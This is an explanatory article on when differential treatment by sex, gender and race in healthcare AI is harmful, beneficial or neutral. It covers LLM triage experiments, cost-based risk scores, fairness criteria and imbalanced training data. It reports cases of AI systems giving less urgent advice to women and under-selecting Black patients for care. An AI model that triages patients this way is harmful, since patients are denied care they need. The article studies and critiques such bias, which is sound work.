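# Differential treatment by sex, gender and race in healthcare AI: when its effects are harmful, beneficial or neutral

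## What does it mean for healthcare AI to treat patients differently?

Healthcare AI systems estimate a patient's risk of illness, interpret medical images or answer questions about symptoms. They sometimes give different results for women and men, or for patients of different races. Differential treatment means any systematic difference between such groups in a system's output, its errors or the care that follows. The term applies whether the difference harms patients, helps them or changes nothing that matters to them.

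*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) shows how large such a difference can be. Wong gave three language models, which are AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language, the same complaint from a patient with two weeks of constant headache that no painkiller relieved, blurred vision, nausea most mornings and occasional spots in the field of view. Only the last sentence varied. It gave the patient's age and, in most versions, said "man" or "woman". Wong ran each version 30 times per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the 25-year-old man to the emergency room in 96.7% of runs and the 25-year-old woman in 6.7%. The figures were 66.7% and 6.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23.3% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. At age 65, none of the three models showed a gap.

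The models rated the symptoms as about equally severe for everyone, so the gap arose between diagnosis and advice. Wong attributes it to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise of pressure inside the skull without a tumour or other evident cause. The condition is five to nine times as common in women, mostly those of childbearing age, and doctors usually manage it outside the emergency room. Claude listed it for every 25-year-old woman. Claude also listed it for the young men, but in 96.7% of their runs it added a possible mass in the skull, which calls for an emergency scan. The explanation fits Gemini less well, because Gemini listed a mass in 87% of the young women's runs but never advised any of them to go to the emergency room.

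Wong argues that these symptoms need urgent examination whatever the cause, since the condition can destroy a patient's sight. But Wong did not ask doctors to assess the cases, so the experiment shows that the advice differed, but not which advice was right. Many of the answers that recommended a doctor's appointment also advised getting one quickly.

Similar cases occurred before today's language models. The Times once reported a complaint about the symptom checker of Babylon Health, a British company whose app served as a virtual family doctor. According to the journalist Lauren Sharkey, the app suggested a panic attack or inflammation to a 60-year-old woman who smoked and had sudden chest pain and nausea, and advised her to contact her doctor within six hours if the symptoms lasted. It advised a man of the same age, who also smoked and had the same symptoms, to go to hospital with a suspected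 heart attack. The University of Edinburgh's *The heart attack gender gap* reports that the app's makers defended the answers as based on probability. That may be true, but it doesn't by itself justify the advice, because a less likely diagnosis can be more dangerous to miss.

### Sex, gender and race, and how records store them

*Raising awareness of sex and gender bias in artificial intelligence and health* (Buslón, Cortés and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the Canadian Institutes of Health Research's definitions of sex and gender. Sex refers to biological attributes such as chromosomes, gene expression, hormones and anatomy. Records usually classify it as female or male, although the attributes vary more than that. Gender refers to the roles, behaviours and identities of women, men and gender-diverse people, and a person's gender identity can change over time. Both affect health. *Sex and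 gender differences and biases in artificial intelligence for biomedicine* (Cirillo, Catuara-Solarz and colleagues, 2020) lists risk factors, age of onset, symptoms and response to treatment among the things that vary with sex or gender.

Race is a social classification of people, and a poor stand-in for ancestry. The category "Asian", for example, can include both a patient with Pakistani ancestors and one with Japanese ancestors. Countries, and even hospitals, define racial categories differently.

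Most medical records hold what researchers call administrative sex, the female or male marker on a person's official documents. This marker can be wrong, and many records have no place for gender or for intersex patients. The two-way split is sometimes built into the infrastructure of a health service. Voluntary Health Scotland's *Policy Briefing INVISIBLE Report 2* (2026) lists screening systems, hospital wards and the design of the CHI number, which identifies each patient in Scotland's health service.

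*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) draws on about 425,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019, from a dataset that AI researchers often use. The column for the patient's sex is labelled "gender". In the part of the data Young and Matthews selected, 53.8% of visits were by female patients and 46.2% by male patients, so every visit was recorded as one or the other. They reduced race to White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Other and Unknown, which treats "Hispanic" as a race, although the US census long asked about it in a separate question. Studies that report on gender therefore often rely on a two-valued sex marker, and those that report on race rely on whatever list the hospital used.

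### Risk scores, image classifiers and language models

A risk score turns facts from a patient's record into a number, such as the chance of a heart attack within ten years. Health systems use these scores to decide which patients should get extra support. Young and Matthews describe one that affected millions of people in the United States and underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used the cost of care as a measurable stand-in, or proxy, for illness.

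Image classifiers take an X-ray, a scan or a photograph of the skin and return a label or a probability. In breast screening, for instance, a classifier can mark the mammograms that a radiologist should look at first.

Language models work with text, and patients can use them without a clinician present. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes an agent for everyday symptom assessment that talks with people about what they feel and proposes possible diagnoses.

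### Three forms of differential treatment

Any of these systems can take sex or race as an input, give a different answer when only the patient's sex or race changes, or make more errors for one group than for another. Each can occur without the others, as a hypothetical clinic shows. The clinic's system decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist.

A system can use a patient's sex without it affecting who gets referred. Suppose a system adds up whole points for symptoms and test results, gives men an extra half point, and refers anyone with five points or more. The half point raises men's scores but never changes a referral, because it can't lift a four to a five. If the other items work equally well for women and men, the error rates are equal too.

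**Changing the answer.** Now suppose the system has no field for sex but reads the family doctor's letter, where pronouns reveal it. Among patients with only jaw pain or only arm pain, it refers those with jaw pain if the letter uses "she" and those with arm pain if it uses "he", and turns the others away. If the two complaints are equally common in both women and men, and equally often a sign of heart disease, the system misses the same share of women and men with heart disease in this group. Yet changing the pronoun would reverse the decision for every one of these patients.

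Researchers look for this behaviour with a paired test, in which they give a system the same case twice and change only the stated sex, gender or race. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the decision changes. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning by Large Language Models*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the first diagnostic steps. They asked four language models for the five most likely diagnoses in each case. At a middle setting for randomness, the lists for the male and female versions differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. The study did not compare two lists for the same version of a case, so an unknown part of this difference is ordinary variation between runs.

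Young and Matthews did check for such variation. They ran 500 emergency cases through Gemini-3-Flash twice without changing anything, and the answers differed in 2 of the 499 usable pairs. When they changed the patient's gender and first name, 11.7% of the answers changed. But when they replaced only the name with another from the same gender and racial group (Keisha with Aaliyah, say), 18.5% changed. They ran that last test through a different online service, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a model can change many of its answers because it is sensitive to small changes in wording generally, so the direction of the changes is better evidence of a sex difference than their number.

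**Making more errors.** Suppose the clinic replaces its system with a score that contains no information about sex. The score puts each patient's risk of heart disease at either 20% or 80%, and the clinic refers everyone who scores above 50%. This cutoff for acting on a system's output is called the threshold. The table gives the results for 100 women and 100 men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
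| Patients given a 20% risk | 80, of whom 16 are ill | 50, of whom 10 are ill |
| Patients given an 80% risk | 20, of whom 16 are ill | 50, of whom 40 are ill |
| All patients with heart disease | 32 | 50 |
| False negative rate (share of the ill whom the score misses) | 16 of 32, or 50% | 10 of 50, or 20% |
| False positive rate (share of the healthy whom the clinic refers) | 4 of 68, or 6% | 10 of 50, or 20% |

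The score is perfectly calibrated for both women and men. In each group, 20% of the patients given a 20% risk are ill, as are 80% of those given an 80% risk. The score doesn't use sex, so changing "female" to "male" on a form would change nothing. Yet the clinic misses half of the women with heart disease and only a fifth of the men who have it.

In this example, heart disease is rarer among women, and the score places more of the ill women in its low-risk group. Young and Matthews cite a proof by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova that, when a condition is more common in one group, a system cannot equalise calibration and both error rates across groups, except in degenerate cases such as perfect prediction. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the clinic lowered it to 10% for women alone, it would miss none of the ill women but refer 64 more healthy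 ones. It would also make sex an input that changes the system's answers.

Real systems can also pass one test of equal treatment and fail another. In the tests by Young and Matthews, language models assigned each case a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which ranks emergency patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the female and male versions of a case different levels in 12.0% of pairs, and it gave the less urgent level to the female version 2.15 times as often as to the male version. Yet among patients the model had placed at the same level, hospital admission rates for women and men never differed by more than 1.3 percentage points, so the model would have passed an audit that checked only calibration.

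*SymptomAI* is a milder example of unequal accuracy, with slightly better diagnoses for women than for men. The researchers attribute this to men seeking care less often, which may leave them less practised at describing what is wrong. If so, the gap comes from what patients type rather than how the system handles their sex.

### Unequal care before AI

AI systems learn from the records and literature of a medical system that already treated patients unequally. *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2026), a review from the University of St Andrews, collected recent evidence on the treatment that women and men receive. The headline of a Europa Press report on the review, *Una revisión de más de 1.100 estudios detecta diferencias en la atención* (2026), cites more than 1,100 studies, but that is the number of results from the literature search.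 After screening, 41 papers from 2018 to 2023 remained. For the same years, the reviewers counted 551 papers on how gender affects the opportunities of health professionals.

Of the 41 papers, 38 studied past patient records, and 33 of these found a significant difference in treatment. Of the 29 that adjusted for other differences between patients, 25 found a significant difference. Women mostly received less treatment than men. In two studies, their adjusted odds of having a procedure to open a blocked heart artery were 0.60 and 0.69 times those of men. Their odds were 0.78 times those of men for a liver transplant in one study, and 0.66 times for clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that has resisted other treatment. Ambulance crews gave women opioids for pain somewhat less often (0.90 times the odds for men).

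The pattern has exceptions. Women with dementia were more likely than men to get medication for it (1.71). Two studies, one of emergency stroke treatment and one of 19 measures of diabetes care, found no difference between women and men. In Chile, women waited longer than men for treatment of five out of sixteen conditions, and men waited longer for two.

Less treatment is also not always worse treatment. Doctors referred women with Parkinson's disease for brain-stimulation surgery far less often than men. Once referred, women and men were about equally likely to have the surgery, and the women who did not have it were more likely to have declined it by choice. Very few of the papers pointed to a guideline that recommends different care by sex, so sound clinical judgement does not seem to fully explain the differences. Veenhuizen and O'Malley still do not call the differences unfair, and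 their material does not allow them to separate what Cirillo and colleagues call desirable bias from undesirable bias. All the record-based results concern administrative sex, 26 of the 41 papers come from the United States, and the review's text and tables contradict each other on diabetes screening for obese children.

The review covers race much less, with only five of its papers reporting on sex and ethnicity together. In one of them, the adjusted odds ratio for a liver transplant was 0.82 for white women and 0.42 for African-American women. Young and Matthews cite other research in which African-American patients in emergency departments received less urgent triage scores and waited longer than white patients with matching cases. They also cite a study of white medical students and trainee doctors in which those who held false beliefs about Black people's biology rated Black patients'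 pain lower and chose less accurate treatment.

Europa Press reports that the St Andrews researchers plan to test whether generative AI, which is trained on this literature and on clinical records, produces the same patterns.

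## How can one tell whether a difference is harmful, beneficial or neutral?

Cirillo and colleagues divide sex and gender biases into desirable and undesirable ones by their effects on patients' wellbeing and access to care. A bias is desirable when it takes sex or gender into account to make diagnosis more precise or treatment more effective. One of their examples is autism, whose symptoms, such as difficulty with conversation and gestures, differ between the sexes in ways that change with age. Separate diagnostic criteria for females and males could therefore help doctors recognise it. Another example is heart medicine, because women and men respond differently to common drugs such as statins and beta blockers, yet doctors prescribe them without regard to sex.

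Deliberately recruiting under-represented groups also counts as desirable bias. Men make up 67% of patients in trials of cardiovascular devices, and most genome-wide association studies, which search DNA for variants linked to disease, focus on white men. Researchers who sought out women and people of other ethnicities would introduce a bias, but it could reveal differences that medicine now overlooks.

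Undesirable bias means unintended or unnecessary discrimination. It arises when people draw conclusions about sex or gender from insufficient or skewed evidence. For instance, women's higher recorded rates of depression may be partly because the diagnostic scales measure symptoms more common in women. HIV is more prevalent among gay and bisexual men, but it is a mistake to conclude that the infection is inherently linked to them.

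This scheme has some limitations. It classifies desirable biases by their effects but undesirable ones partly by the evidence behind them, so a sex-specific rule that rests on poor evidence but happens to help patients fits both categories. Most of the benefits in the examples are predictions of what would happen if doctors or researchers changed their practices. The scheme also has no category for a difference that affects nobody.

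*Not all biases are bad* (Pot, Kieusseyan and Prainsack, 2021), a paper on machine learning in radiology, allows for such differences. It distinguishes an inequality, which is any difference in health between people, from an inequity, which is an unjust one. Earlier deaths in one group are an inequity if they result from a lack of clean water or healthcare, but only an inequality if they result from the members' enjoyment of risky sports. A difference can also become unjust because society could remedy it and doesn't. For example, breaking a leg in a football match is bad luck, but leaving it untreated would be unjust. On this view, justice depends on how institutions treat people as well as on how health is distributed, so clinicians who regard overweight patients as morally deficient also act unjustly. The paper considers a bias unproblematic if it increases equity or at least does not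 reduce it.

Some biases are worth creating. Certain colour contrasts are harder to see on dark skin, so developers of a classifier for skin disease might deliberately include a higher proportion of photographs of dark skin than the proportion of people with dark skin in the population.

In a *Letter to the editor* (2021), Iannessi, Beaumont and Bertrand agreed that AI systems in radiology carry biases, some of them useful, but objected to adding one bias to offset another. They argued that such corrections have political motives and that radiologists can't allow for corrections they don't know about. Balancing the training data between chosen groups may also make the algorithm worse for other groups that nobody has identified. They compared a biased algorithm to a weighing scale that reads 5 kg too low for rich people only. Making it read 5 kg too low for poor people as well would treat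 both groups equally but give everyone the wrong weight, whereas a proper repair would remove the error. They would accept a correction only if it brought patients more medical benefit and the radiologist knew about it.

The scale is a good argument against levelling down, which means making groups equal by worsening results for the better-served one, but a weaker argument against oversampling. Extra photographs of dark skin don't falsify anyone's result, and they make the algorithm more likely to be right for people with dark skin. Pot and Prainsack (2021), in their *Reply to Letter to the Editor*, said that they had never proposed less accurate algorithms or worse care for privileged patients, and that oversampling suits only some very specific cases. They also denied that medicine is neutral, and argued that even accuracy involves a choice, because someone has to decide whether the data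 should represent the hospital's patients, the city's or the country's. Their reply doesn't resolve the worry about unidentified groups, but developers can investigate it by testing an algorithm on more groups. Iannessi and colleagues accept corrections that benefit patients, so the two sides are closer than their exchange suggests.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "bias". The philosophers Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use it for any deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. In the figures they cite, women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the make-up of the population, but whether either deviation is wrong depends on its causes. Their medical example is an algorithm that allocates healthcare and so affects the population's future health.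 Its developers might train it on data that reflect the distribution they want instead of the present one. The algorithm would then deviate from a statistical standard in order to meet a moral one. A complaint of bias is therefore uninformative unless the person making it says which standard they mean.

### Three comparisons

Choosing a standard for a medical AI system mostly means choosing whether to compare a patient's treatment with that of a similar patient from another group, with what the patient needs, or with the care the patient would have received without the system. These comparisons can lead to different verdicts, as Wong's headache experiment shows. In that experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a young man to the emergency room far more often than a young woman with the same symptoms.

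The first test is whether a model treats like cases equally, which means making similar predictions for similar people. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a review of fairness in machine learning for health, traces this idea to Aristotle. However, there is no agreed way to measure similarity in medicine. If only symptoms count, Wong's two patients are identical and the model treated them unequally. But raised pressure inside the skull, the condition that Wong says explains the gap, is much more common in women, so anyone who regards sex as a clinical fact can deny that the cases are alike. The test works best when sex or race has no bearing on the decision, as in the 50 cases that Tsintsiper and colleagues wrote for that purpose.

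Comparing care with need requires knowing what care each patient should have received. If Wong is right that both patients need urgent examination, the model gave the man good advice and the woman bad advice. But if a prompt doctor's appointment is safe for her, the difference in advice matches a difference in need, and sending both patients to hospital would have meant an unnecessary visit for her. Without doctors' assessments of the cases, it is unclear which is true.

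Clinicians' judgments do not always answer the question, either. Pot and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists were less likely to detect malignant breast lesions in women from ethnic minorities or with low incomes. If researchers treated those readings as correct, an algorithm that missed the same lesions would look accurate.

Whether the advice helps or harms the woman depends on what she would have done without the model. If she would have gone on taking painkillers at home, advice to see a doctor helps her, even though the man gains more. If she would have phoned a nurse who told her to go to hospital, the model has made her care worse. The gap between the woman and the man is the same in both cases. A system can also widen a gap while improving care for everyone, or close it while leaving everyone worse off.

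Few experiments on language models make this comparison, because it requires measuring ordinary care. Ordinary care is also sometimes a low standard. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which the urgency levels that emergency departments assigned differed by sex, race, language or insurance. A model that did slightly better would be an improvement, but some patients would still get less care than they need.

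It is therefore hard to call a model fair or unfair on its own. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that fairness depends on how a policy that uses the model affects outcomes where it is deployed. They add that even an accurate model can do harm and widen disparities.

### Why more care is not always better

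A group that gets more tests, referrals or urgency may be worse off for it, because triage errors can lead to too much care as well as too little. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (2026) lists delayed diagnosis, inappropriate self-management and unnecessary escalation among the possible results. Gao and colleagues give the example of software that screens emergency patients for COVID-19. If it raises more false alarms in one group, that group undergoes more unnecessary testing. A model that predicts readmission to hospital can likewise flag too many elderly patients and expose them to needless interventions and stress. A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a nasal swab, but after a suspicious mammogram it may mean a biopsy and weeks of worry.

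Whether a "high-risk" label helps or harms someone also depends on how people use it. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) studies scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A high score can lead to a stricter penalty, but it can also benefit the defendant if officials use the scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. In medicine, a high score might lead to extra support from a nurse or to an unnecessary operation.

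Extra care can also stigmatise. A hypothetical system that suggests an HIV test to every gay man, whatever he came in for, might find infections that doctors would otherwise miss. But a man with a sprained ankle might conclude that the clinic sees him mainly as a risk of infection. Pot and colleagues count this kind of disrespect as unjust, whatever the effect on his health.

Urgency in an emergency department is also relative. If a model triages Black patients as more urgent than white patients with the same complaint, it may offset past undertriage or delay someone who is sicker, depending on who else is waiting.

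A difference in output may also have no effect on patients' outcomes. The hypothetical clinic in the previous section added half a point to men's scores, but this changed no referrals. Clinicians can also ignore a recommendation, as they tend to do after many false alarms, or correct it. Danks and London therefore recommend judging the whole system, including the person who acts on the output, since a bias in one part can cancel a bias in another. Equal outputs can also lead to unequal outcomes. Gao and colleagues note that fewer than 20% of rural emergency departments in Canada have their own CT scanner, so software that reads CT scans equally well for everyone would still help rural patients less.

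### The signed triage shift

Because more urgency can be good or bad, a useful measure has to record the direction of a change. For an audit of ten language models on children's emergency cases, Aljohani and colleagues subtracted one ESI level from another:

*triage shift = ESI level with the descriptor − ESI level without it*

The descriptor is a phrase about the patient, such as a race or type of insurance, and the rest of the case stays the same. A higher ESI number means less urgency, so a positive shift does too. Suppose a model puts a case at level 3 when the text doesn't mention sex, at level 4 when it says "woman" and at level 2 when it says "man". The shift is +1 for "woman" and −1 for "man", so the model rates the woman two levels less urgent than the man.

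An average shift can mislead, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. One model in the audit changed its answer in about 41% of comparisons, yet its average shift was almost exactly zero. Aljohani and colleagues therefore also report the average size of the shifts regardless of sign, and what share went up and what share went down.

The label "undertriage shift" for every positive shift is accurate only if the triage level the model assigned without the descriptor was right. If the patient belonged at level 4 and the model moved from 3 to 4, it corrected an overtriage. Judging whether a shift is harmful or beneficial requires a reference level that clinicians have set for the case, because the sign shows only the direction of the change.

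### Fairness criteria and why they conflict

When a system sorts patients by whether they need action, researchers often judge it by comparing rates between groups. Equal error rates mean that the system misses the same share of ill patients in each group and wrongly flags the same share of healthy ones. Equal calibration means that patients with the same score are equally likely to be ill, whichever group they belong to. If the system gives only a yes or no, a positive result is then right equally often in each group. Demographic parity means that the system flags the same share of each group, even if illness is more common in one of them.

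Suppose a test detects a disease in 80% of the people who have it (its sensitivity) and is negative for 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Both figures are the same for women and men, but 5% of the women and 10% of the men have the disease.

| | 1,000 women | 1,000 men |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 50 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Ill and missed | 10 | 20 |
| Healthy and flagged | 95 | 90 |
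| All flagged | 135 | 170 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 40 of 135, or 29.6% | 80 of 170, or 47.1% |

The test misses 20% of the ill and flags 10% of the healthy in both groups, so its error rates are equal. But 29.6% of the flagged women are ill, compared with 47.1% of the flagged men. A doctor who knew only the combined figure, 39.3%, would overestimate a flagged woman's risk and underestimate a flagged man's. The test also fails demographic parity, since it flags 13.5% of the women and 17% of the men.

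The proof by Chouldechova shows why this is no accident of the numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group that has the disease, FNR and FPR its false negative and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of positive results that are right. In any group, the ratio of false alarms to correct alarms is (1 − PPV)/PPV. The same ratio is also (1 − *p*) × FPR divided by *p* × (1 − FNR), since false alarms come from the healthy and correct alarms from the ill. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

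*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of *p*, the right-hand side differs between them, so their false positive rates must also differ, except in extreme cases.

For a positive result in the example to be right 47.1% of the time for women, as it is for men, while the test still catches 40 of the 50 women who are ill, it could flag only 45 healthy women instead of 95. Their false positive rate would then be 4.7%, against 10% for men. This would benefit women, but it requires a more accurate test, not just a different threshold. It would be easier to equalise the results by making them worse for men. If the test flagged 190 healthy men instead of 90, a positive result would be right 29.6% of the time for both sexes, but there would be 100 more false alarms and no extra man diagnosed. Demographic parity would also add false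 alarms. If the test flagged 170 women instead of 135, at least 25 of the additional 35 would be healthy, because it had missed only 10 ill women.

Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The score's maker and others replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both races. Both sides' figures were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score that meant the same risk for both races could not also have had equal error rates.

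Because of this conflict, unequal error rates alone don't show that a model is faulty. Pfohl and colleagues worked out how the best possible predictor would behave under different assumptions about how groups differ. If the same risk factors cause a disease in the same way in women and men, but are more common in men, the best model is calibrated for both sexes and its error rates generally differ between them. If instead the disease produces the same signs in both sexes but is more common in men, as in the table, a model without access to sex has equal error rates. Adding sex should then make its predictions more accurate and its error rates unequal. These results assume that the data are sound and that accurate prediction serves every group. If the records understate illness in one group, a model that matches them perfectly can still underestimate illness in that group.

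Gao and colleagues recommend choosing a fairness criterion that fits the use. For software that looks for disease on chest X-rays, equal false negative rates across groups matter most because a missed case is the worst error. For COVID-19 screening, both false negative and false positive rates should be balanced across groups. Medical researchers seldom use demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups, because many diseases are more common in one group. Multiple sclerosis, for example, is more common in women.

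### What a verdict of "neutral" requires

A statistically non-significant difference between groups does not show that they fare equally, though researchers often report it as no difference. If a classifier misses 10 of 50 ill women and 5 of 50 ill men, the gap is 10 percentage points and is not significant (*p* is about 0.16). But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 4 points in women's favour to 24 points against them. These results are therefore compatible with both a harmless system and one that misses far more women than men.

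Under an ordinary significance test, a small study makes a model more likely to pass. Equivalence testing avoids this by reversing the burden of proof. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), which concerns prices rather than medicine, describes the procedure. The tester sets a tolerance, the largest gap that would not matter, and assumes that the true gap is at least that large. The model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the tolerance, so a small study will usually fail to clear it.

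Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) applied this reasoning to their own company's product in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*. The system reads medical records and recommends that a health insurer approve a treatment or pass the request to a human reviewer. They counted each disagreement with a trained nurse as an error and set a tolerance of 5 percentage points for the gap in error rates between groups. In 6,505 cases, the error rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men. The confidence interval for the gap ran from −1.7 to +0.7 points, well within the tolerance.

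The gap by race was about as small (6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients) and was not significant. But only 920 records stated the patient's race, and the study had a 51% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. Once the analysis accounted for the insurer's guideline for each treatment and one other patient characteristic, the confidence intervals extended past the tolerance. Selvaraj and colleagues rightly called the result for race inconclusive.

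The paper's conclusion about sex follows from its own rule, but the rule is lenient. With error rates of around 6%, a tolerance of 5 percentage points would allow one group to have nearly twice the error rate of another. The measure also adds together wrong approvals and unnecessary reviews, which affect patients differently, so the totals could match even if women had more of one and men more of the other.

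Large studies have the opposite problem, because they make trivial gaps statistically significant. *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department* (Hindiyeh, Kurd and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,447 visits to a Jerusalem hospital where nurses did the triage without AI. Women waited 10.9 minutes on average to see a triage nurse, and men waited 10.3. The difference was highly significant, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 0.9 minutes, but Hindiyeh and colleagues judged it too small to matter. There is no established threshold for a harmful delay, but they mention that some experts would worry about a delay of more than five minutes for severely ill patients. The whole confidence interval is far below that.

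An average can still hide a group that fares worse. Women aged 85 or over had 0.79 times men's odds of seeing the nurse within 15 minutes, a wider gap than among younger patients. Hindiyeh and colleagues did not follow patients beyond triage, so their data can support a verdict of "neutral" for the wait to see a nurse but not for later treatment.

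## Why do clinical models make more mistakes for some groups of patients?

Researchers who look for unequal performance in clinical models usually find it. *Unequal outcomes*, an article from SRI, a research institute at the University of Toronto, describes how the physician Michael Colacci and colleagues reviewed 91 studies that tested such models for bias. Nearly three-quarters of the studies found bias, mostly against disadvantaged groups. The share of all clinical models that are biased may be lower, since researchers may choose to test models they already have doubts about, and journals tend to favour positive findings.

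The causes differ from model to model. Developers may have chosen the wrong thing to predict, or trained the model on too few patients from one group. The measurements the model uses may be less accurate for some people, and the diagnoses it learns from may include doctors' mistakes. Each cause needs a different fix, and some don't show up in an ordinary accuracy test.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

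The best-known case is a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply scores of this type to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one score's inputs, predictions and target, together with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Outside researchers rarely get access to all of this data.

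The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims to predict how much a patient's care will cost in the following year. The claims list the patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. The algorithm doesn't use race. The health system treats the predicted cost as a measure of need. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualify for the programme. For those above the 55th, the health system asks their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

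The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The score would therefore have passed an audit of its calibration against cost.

But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Less of the money went on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other possible reasons, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, patients' distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes towards Black patients. Because less was spent on them, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to reach the same predicted cost. At the 97th percentile of predicted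 cost, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

The difference harmed Black patients, because the programme exists to help the sickest people and its places are limited. To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

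Doctors made the final enrollment decisions for many patients, but they did little to correct the under-selection of Black patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

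| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, to 26.7%, and the group as a whole was sicker. The model forecast spending less accurately, which matters to an insurer that wants to save money but less to a programme meant to keep people well. The 26.7% is a more realistic guide to what a new target can achieve than the simulated 46.5%.

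The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the two teams replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The teams tested the improved ranking on existing records, so they did not measure whether it made any patient healthier.

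Obermeyer discussed how far the industry has come since then in *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from the American health policy organisation KFF. Later that year, Runquist (2026) warned in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight to detect inequity. Without that oversight, a cost target is easy to miss because the model does not include race and its forecasts are accurate.

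### Too few women, or too few men, in the training data

A model can be trained to predict the right thing and still learn too little about some patients. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested this by training a neural network to recognise 14 chest diseases in X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They varied the share of women in the training images from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. The number of training images stayed the same, as did the number of women's and men's images for each disease. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections.

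Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Models trained on only one sex did worse on the other. Even when the under-represented sex made up a quarter of the images, its average AUC was significantly lower than with balanced data. The same tendency appeared with two other types of neural network and in CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from Stanford.

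Models trained on equal numbers of women and men did about as well on each sex as models trained on that sex alone, although they were trained on only half as many images of it. Imbalance therefore harms whichever sex is missing from the training data, and adding images of that sex need not make the model worse for the other. The large X-ray collections are less imbalanced than the experiment's extremes. Men account for 56.5% of the NIH images and about 60% of CheXpert's, so imbalance by sex is probably a smaller problem there than it would be in a dataset that was three-quarters male.

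Training data can be even less balanced by skin colour. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* warns that diagnostic models may do worse on darker skin because developers train them mostly on images of lighter-skinned patients. The likely harm to darker-skinned patients is a missed or wrong diagnosis.

Some patients can also be missing from the data for practical reasons. *Bias by Design?* (Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés, 2025) describes data collection for a Spanish project on diseases of old age. Most participants lived in cities, because the hospitals were there, and one study recruited at a private hospital, whose patients tend to be wealthier. A study of Parkinson's disease had noticeably few women aged 80 to 89. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, the women were two to four years younger on average than the men in every diagnostic group, so a model could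 treat an effect of age as a sign of disease. The project had not measured how these gaps affected any model's errors.

### When balancing the data is not enough

Balanced training did not close every gap. In *Assessing Bias in Medical AI*, Ganz, Holm and Feragen (2021) discussed the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) results from the experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues. The model trained only on women had the best results of any model for women and the worst for men, yet it still did better on men than on women. They suggested that the cause is biological, because breast tissue covers part of the lungs in an X-ray and lowers the contrast.

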